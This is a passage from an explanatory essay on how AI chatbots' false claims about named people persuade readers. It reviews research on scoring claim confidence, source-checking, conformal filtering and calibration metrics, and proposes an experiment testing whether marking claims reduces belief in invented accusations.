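No published experiment appears to have varied the number of true details around a false claim in an AI answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its 304 participants each judged 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, on a 0–100 slider before and after reading an AI message. Some messages contained one fact and one citation, while others had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics.

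The detailed messages moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. (The paper's text gives an average shift of 11.6 points for both kinds of message, presumably a misprint.) But the AI was always right on the factual statements, so the experiment shows that detail makes people more willing to accept a true answer, not whether it does the same for a false one. The detailed messages also contained more facts, more citations and more statistics, so any of the three could have caused the extra shift.

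Tone also affected how persuasive the messages were. Neutral messages, the model's default, moved belief by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic messages and 10.6 for hedged ones. A flat statement that a court convicted Ms A may therefore be more convincing than one that begins with "undoubtedly".

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read AI reasoning that was sometimes flawed. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 1.99 among people who noticed the error, 3.12 among those who missed it, and 3.23 when the reasoning had no errors. Unnoticed errors therefore barely reduced trust. The people who noticed errors may have been more sceptical to begin with, so noticing the error may not explain the whole drop to 1.99. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 users, found that hallucinations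 led people to adjust their trust to the situation instead of distrusting the AI in general.

The texts in Do and Geyer's experiment are the most similar to Ms A's biography, because an AI wrote them about named people and they mix true and false claims. But the experiment varied how the false claims appeared, not how many true claims surrounded them, and its main result is about trust in the AI. These studies make carry-over from AI answers plausible, but the direct evidence for it still comes from the dressing-up experiments, which used texts about general knowledge.

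A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could teach people several facts about invented accountants, then show them a chatbot's biography of each one that includes the same accusation alongside none, three or nine of those facts. To test the source model, some participants would get the facts from a friend and only the accusation from the chatbot. Everyone would rate the accusation and the chatbot separately. The accusation should be true for half of the accountants, with a court record that participants could look up, because true details might make people less likely to check.

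## Marking which claims are grounded, and measuring whether the marks are right

A chatbot could help the man by marking each of the ten claims about Ms A with a note such as "her practice's website confirms this" or "no source found". To do this, it has to split its reply into atomic claims and score each one, based on how consistently the model repeats the claim, the model's stated confidence, or a search for documents. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines confidence in a claim as the probability that evidence supports it. Only the search-based score uses that evidence directly, so the other scores are indirect estimates.

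### Repeating the question

Suppose the system asks the model "who is Ms A?" ten more times. If nine replies place her in York and three mention a fraud conviction, the York claim scores 0.9 and the conviction claim 0.3. A model tends to repeat what it learned from many texts, while its guesses vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, guessed three different birthdays for Kalai.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested this on biographies of 500 people by five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

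1. The model writes a biography, then ten alternatives from the same prompt.
2. A language model splits the original into claims, typically about 25.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, estimates the probability that each alternative implies the claim.
4. The claim's score is the average of those ten probabilities.

When the researchers compared a true claim with a false one, the true claim had the higher score 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. More elaborate ways of comparing the replies improved this by less than one percentage point, and using more than five alternatives added almost nothing.

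Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims raised the share that were true from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones and 27 of the 72 true ones.

Turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model's answers agreed worked much worse, at 62% to 65%. Many claims don't correspond to a question with one right answer. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has at least five, since she is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. Accusations would probably cause a different problem. "What crime did the court convict Ms A of?" assumes there was a conviction, so the model might keep answering "fraud" only because it was asked to name a crime.

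Scores based on repetition also penalise true details that the model seldom mentions. Ms A's rowing club might appear in two replies out of ten and score lower than the fraud. A model can also repeat a mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two newer models about 100 trivia questions. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors appeared again in all three extra answers, as did two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

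### Asking the model how sure it is

Having the model state its confidence in each claim takes less work. Meyer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek Flash, which wrote five claims about each of 20 people. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. The model was rightly less confident in the contradicted claims, but few readers would take "83% certain" as a warning. The 0.83 is also a rough estimate, because Wikipedia contradicted only five claims.

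On the trivia questions, stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for repetition. For biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found that repetition worked better than stated confidence. Newer models may be better at judging their answers, but Meyer and colleagues also used short answers and only three repeats, so it is unclear which method works better for biographies.

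The wording of the request also matters. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different words, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead of right, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed the 80% threshold. A chatbot that flagged claims below 80% would therefore flag different claims depending on the wording of a prompt its readers never see.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute some of this overconfidence to suggestibility. A model with little information on a subject tends to accept whatever claim the question contains. It might give 60% to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, corrects for this by testing the claim against alternatives that the model writes itself, called distractors. With invented numbers,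 it would treat the claim that Ms A opened her practice in 2011 like this:

1. The model states a confidence of 0.8 in the claim.
2. It writes the distractors "2009" and "2013" and, asked about each separately, gives them 0.7 and 0.5.
3. Only one of the years can be right, but the three numbers add up to 2.0. Dividing 0.8 by 2.0 gives 0.4.
4. If three of five repeated biographies say 2011, repetition gives 0.6. The final score is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.5.

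The method leaves the stated confidence unchanged if the total is below 1. It also gives less weight to distractors that duplicate one another or don't contradict the claim.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested two small open models on biographies of 183 people. In this table, calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of claims that were true, so lower is better. Ranking is how often a true claim scored higher than a false one:

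| Method | Calibration error, Qwen3-8B | Ranking, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, Gemma-3-4B | Ranking, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 63% | 0.527 | 68% |
| Repetition | 0.162 | 77% | 0.197 | 79% |
| Distractors alone | 0.191 | 68% | 0.123 | 73% |
| Distractors and repetition (DINCO) | 0.076 | 77% | 0.172 | 79% |

DINCO's percentages were more accurate than those from repetition, but it was no better at telling true claims from false ones. A reader who only wants to know which claims to doubt would gain little from DINCO's extra work.

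Accusations are also harder to handle this way than dates. "A court convicted her of theft" would do little to lower the score of "a court convicted her of fraud", since both could be true. The correction depends on the model writing the distractor "no court has ever convicted her".

Developers can also train a model to estimate its confidence better. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model that learns to give each claim a confidence score while it reasons and then uses those scores to decide what to include in its answer.

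### Checking each claim against sources

A model's confidence in a claim doesn't show whether a source supports it. The model might be 95% confident about the fraud because it learned from a report about someone else with the same name, and only 40% confident about the rowing club even though the club's website names Ms A as treasurer. Only the claim about the club is grounded, and the system has to look for the website to find that out.

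*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether claims are grounded in four stages. It splits the text into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, retrieves passages from Wikipedia or Google, and calculates the probability that the passages support the claim. Each claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each passage with a 99% chance. A language model then judges whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it.

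In one example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, so the claim scores 0.32. When the system finds a third passage that contradicts the second, the score rises to 0.59. If the system finds no relevant passages at all, the score stays at 0.5, which means there is no evidence either way, not that the claim is true half the time.

The team tested the system on 157 biographies by ChatGPT that people had already checked. On average, a biography had 31 claims, and people had found support for 20 of them. The best version, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B, marked 19 as supported, two as contradicted and nine as undecided. It compared each claim with every passage retrieved for the biography. When the system used only the passages retrieved for that claim, it found support for 13.

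The nine undecided claims matter most for Ms A, because sources seldom contradict an invented conviction. *HAD*, a classification of AI errors by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), calls this kind of claim "fictional attribution", meaning an invention about something real that reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. A chatbot that marked only contradicted claims would leave the invented fraud conviction unmarked. But if it marked every undecided claim and searched only Wikipedia, it would mark all ten claims about Ms A.

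FactReasoner also scores the whole text by averaging −P log P over its claims, where P is the probability that a claim is true. A lower score is supposed to mean a more truthful text, but the formula gives zero both when every claim is certainly true and when every claim is certainly false. The paper incorrectly gives the score in the second case as infinity. This flaw doesn't affect the probabilities for individual claims, which are more useful here.

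None of the four stages checks whether a passage is about the right person, so FactReasoner could mistake a namesake's conviction for Ms A's, as FActScore can.

Models also make mistakes when checking claims. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models to find them. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85%, with half credit for answering "uncertain", while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Models were worse at identifying the false words than at detecting that a passage contained an error. Web search helped a group of Qwen models, but incomplete or poorly matched results limited the gain.

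The researchers also wrote descriptions of things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" to 93% of the English ones, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for 2% and called nearly all the others false. Qwen's answers were right in this test, but a checker that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise might also reject Ms A's rowing club. This part of the test included no real but obscure people, so we can't tell from it whether Qwen would reject them too.

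### Dropping claims until an error rate is met

Whichever score a system uses, it still needs a cutoff. *Conformal filtering* chooses one from biographies that people have already checked and guarantees how often the filtered text will be free of false claims. Suppose a developer has 99 checked biographies and wants everything that remains to be true in 80% of future ones:

1. In each checked biography, find the highest score that any false claim received.
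2. Sort these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 80th as the cutoff.
3. In a new biography, keep only the claims that score above the cutoff.

This works because the new biography also has a highest-scoring false claim, even though nobody knows which one it is. If the new biography comes from the same population as the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has an 80% chance of being in the lowest 80 places, and then the filter removes every false claim. In general, if α is the failure rate that the developer will accept,

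P(every claim kept is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, although the filter then has to remove more claims to meet it.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested such filters on eight kinds of text, with 300 examples of each and a target of 80%. They compared a single cutoff for everything with an adaptive one, which depends on the wording of the prompt. These are three of the results for the open model Gemma-3 12B:

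| Subject | Texts with no false claims left, single cutoff | Texts with no false claims left, adaptive cutoff | Claims removed, single cutoff | Claims removed, adaptive cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Films | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The single cutoff met its target on average by being too strict on films and too lenient on artworks and biographies. The adaptive cutoff largely fixed this, but both kinds of cutoff removed about 81% of the *true* claims across all subjects. At that rate, a filter would keep only about two of the nine true claims about Ms A, though better scores would let it keep more.

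The guarantee is an average over similar prompts, so it doesn't give Ms A an 80% chance of an accurate biography. It also treats all false claims alike. Suppose 100 of 1,000 biographies contain a false accusation, and the filter removes every error except those accusations. Then 90% of the biographies are free of false claims, which exceeds the filter's 80% target.

The developer also needs checked biographies that resemble the new one. Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages are a poor match for a biography of an accountant in York. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a filter's guarantee could fail in systems that retrieve sources when the prompts changed or the retrieved material included distractions.

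Filters can also meet a strict target by deleting everything, because an empty answer contains no false claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often anything remains and how often the non-empty answers are entirely true. For example, if a system returns nothing half the time and 80% of all its answers count as correct, only 60% of its non-empty answers are entirely true.

The system in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) generates several complete answers rather than cutting answers up, and multiplies the scores of the claims in each. Ten claims at 0.95 give 0.60, but if one scores 0.5, the product falls to 0.32. The system chooses only among answers that score above a cutoff, and "I don't know who that is" is always available as an alternative.

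They tested this on 682 people. At high targets, the answers were more complete than those from an ordinary filter, but a slightly larger share of them contained at least one error, because refusals count towards the guarantee. An AI judge rated the new system's output lower on average when refusals were included, apparently because it rated heavily cut answers above refusals, though Ms A might well prefer the refusal.

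A developer could instead set a separate target for accusations. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a version of the guarantee that holds for each group of examples separately. Biographies that accuse someone of a crime could be one such group, but with a target of 99%, the method would have to remove everything unless it had at least 99 checked examples from that group. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average across the people whom the model accuses, not for Ms A specifically.

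### What to do with a doubtful claim

Omitting a doubtful claim protects Ms A if the claim is false, but if it is true, the man may hire someone who has stolen from clients. Omission also removes information unevenly, because models have less information about some people than about others. Meyer and colleagues warn against filters that systematically suppress information about underrepresented groups.

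Hedging a claim keeps the information but also the accusation, and Ms A could lose the client over even a slight suspicion. Hedging also makes readers less likely to believe true claims. That is acceptable for the number of employees, where a wrong figure does little damage.

A link lets the man check for himself, but the system must first find a page that supports the claim. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models trained to judge whether a page supports a claim did at least as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation. A larger problem than the computation is that a link gives false reassurance when nobody opens it.

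For serious allegations, a developer could set a stricter rule:

1. Recognise that the claim accuses a named person of a crime or serious misconduct.
2. Find a named source, such as a court record or a newspaper report, that makes the same accusation.
3. Match the person in the source to the subject by details other than the name, such as age, address or occupation.
4. Check whether the source reports an arrest, a charge or a conviction, and whether a court later overturned it.
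5. State the allegation and name the source, or leave the allegation out.

The matching has to be strict. Ashley MacIsaac shared a surname and a region with the man in the articles, so those two details would not have distinguished them. The source must also identify the person as the offender, or the rule would not protect someone like Martin Bernklau, whose name appears beside crimes because he reported on them.

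The system would leave out some true accusations. Suppose a model is about to accuse 100 people and is right about 50 of them. The system finds a proper source for 40 of the true accusations, and for two of the false ones it accepts a source about someone else with the same name. It then states 42 accusations, about 95% of them true, instead of 100, of which half are true. It leaves out ten true ones, perhaps because the court records aren't online.

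The rule also works only if the chatbot recognises an allegation. "She left her last firm after some money went missing" mentions no crime but could do the same damage. When the search finds nothing, the chatbot should not report that to someone who only asked who Ms A is, because "I found no evidence that she committed fraud" would suggest to him that she might have.

### Why one calibration figure is not enough

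Researchers test whether a system's stated confidence is accurate by checking how often its claims are true. To calculate *calibration error*, they group the claims by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. They measure the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of true claims, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its group.

The *Brier score* averages an error calculated separately for each claim. The error is (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A claim given 90% confidence has an error of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Giving every claim 50% always produces a score of 0.25. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on biographies, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.431, much worse than 0.25, while DINCO scored 0.202, only a little better.

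Both measures can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about people. Of these, 900 are peripheral and 95% true, and 100 are central and 50% true. The model gives every claim 90%:

| | Peripheral claims (900) | Central claims (100) | All claims (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are true | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gap | 5 points too low | 40 points too high | 0.5 points too low |
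| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.410 | 0.086 |
| Brier score if the model stated 95% and 50% | 0.048 | 0.250 | 0.068 |

All 1,000 claims have the same stated confidence, so they form one group with a calibration error of half a point. The model is 40 points too confident about the claims that could make someone lose a job, even though half a point would be an excellent result for any of the methods above. The overall Brier score does indicate a problem, but 0.086 and 0.068 look similar, and readers can't tell from either number that nearly all of the difference comes from the central claims.

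The average of the two gaps, weighted by size, is 8.5 points, which still looks much better than 40. Developers should therefore report calibration for central claims separately. None of the biography results described above separates accusations from details such as birthplaces.

Even a separate calibration figure is not enough, because a model that gave every central claim 50% would have no calibration error in this example. A model that gave 90% to half of the central claims and 10% to the rest would also have no calibration error if 90% of the first group and 10% of the second were true. Its marks would be far more useful, however, and its Brier score for central claims would be 0.09 instead of 0.25.

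A hundred central claims are too few for a precise estimate. If 50 of them are true, the real rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way takes about 385 central claims. If only one claim in ten is central, that means collecting about 3,850 claims.

People also have to verify the labels. In Meyer and colleagues' audit, an AI checker marked 20 biography claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and the researchers corrected 15 of those labels by hand. When a checker wrongly labels a true claim false, a model that was rightly confident in that claim looks overconfident.

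### Testing the marks on readers

Accurate marks are useful only if they change what readers believe. The proposed experiment with invented accountants could test whether they do, as well as testing for carry-over. In it, readers see an accusation alongside zero, three or nine details they have already learned.

Half of the participants would see every claim marked "source found" or "no source found", and the other half would see no marks, which makes six groups. Each participant would rate every claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) and say whether they would hire the person.

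Subtracting belief in a false accusation without the details from belief in it with them gives the carry-over. These invented results show the calculation:

| | No details | Three details | Nine details | Carry-over from nine details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 30 | 38 | 45 | 15 points |
| Marks | 12 | 14 | 16 | 4 points |

Here, the marks would reduce belief in the accusation at every level of detail and cut carry-over by 11 points. Part of the drop in carry-over might be an artefact, because belief may have less room to vary once the marks have pushed it close to zero. Researchers should therefore report the ratings as well as the difference.

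Belief in the true details should stay high, and so should belief in true accusations marked "source found".

Real marks will sometimes be wrong, so another group should see "source found" beside the false accusation. This may be the most dangerous case, since the familiar details and the mark would both make the accusation more believable. Another useful group would read nine details it had not learned beforehand. If carry-over appeared there too, recognising the details could not explain it.

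The chatbot's developer should not decide which claims are central. Before the experiment, researchers could ask people who would use the claims, such as clients choosing an accountant, how much each one would change their decision. People who have been the subject of false claims should also take part, because they may know of harms that clients overlook.

These judges will disagree. When two annotators checked whether the errors inserted for Xu and colleagues' test fitted their definitions, they agreed 80.6% of the time. Similar agreement on which claims are central could mean very little, because two people who each label one claim in ten as central at random will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both call nearly everything peripheral.

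*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is only moderate. For the reader test, researchers can avoid the problem by choosing an accusation that every judge calls central. When they measure calibration on real biographies, they should report one figure for the claims that all judges call central and another for those that most judges do.

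The number of participants needed depends on how much the marks help. In Szegőfi's first experiment, accurate statements raised belief in a false claim by about 0.4 standard deviations. If each person rates one accusation, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect carry-over of that size four times out of five. Testing whether marks reduce carry-over takes more people, because the comparison involves four groups, each with its own random error. That test would need about 200 people in each of the six main groups, or 1,200 in all, if the marks removed carry-over completely, and about 4,700 in all if they halved it.

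Each participant could judge several invented people, which would reduce these numbers. But participants would then get used to the marks and might treat the tenth mark differently from the first. The researchers could also contact everyone again a week later and ask what they remember about the person, to find out whether they remember the accusation but forget how it was marked.
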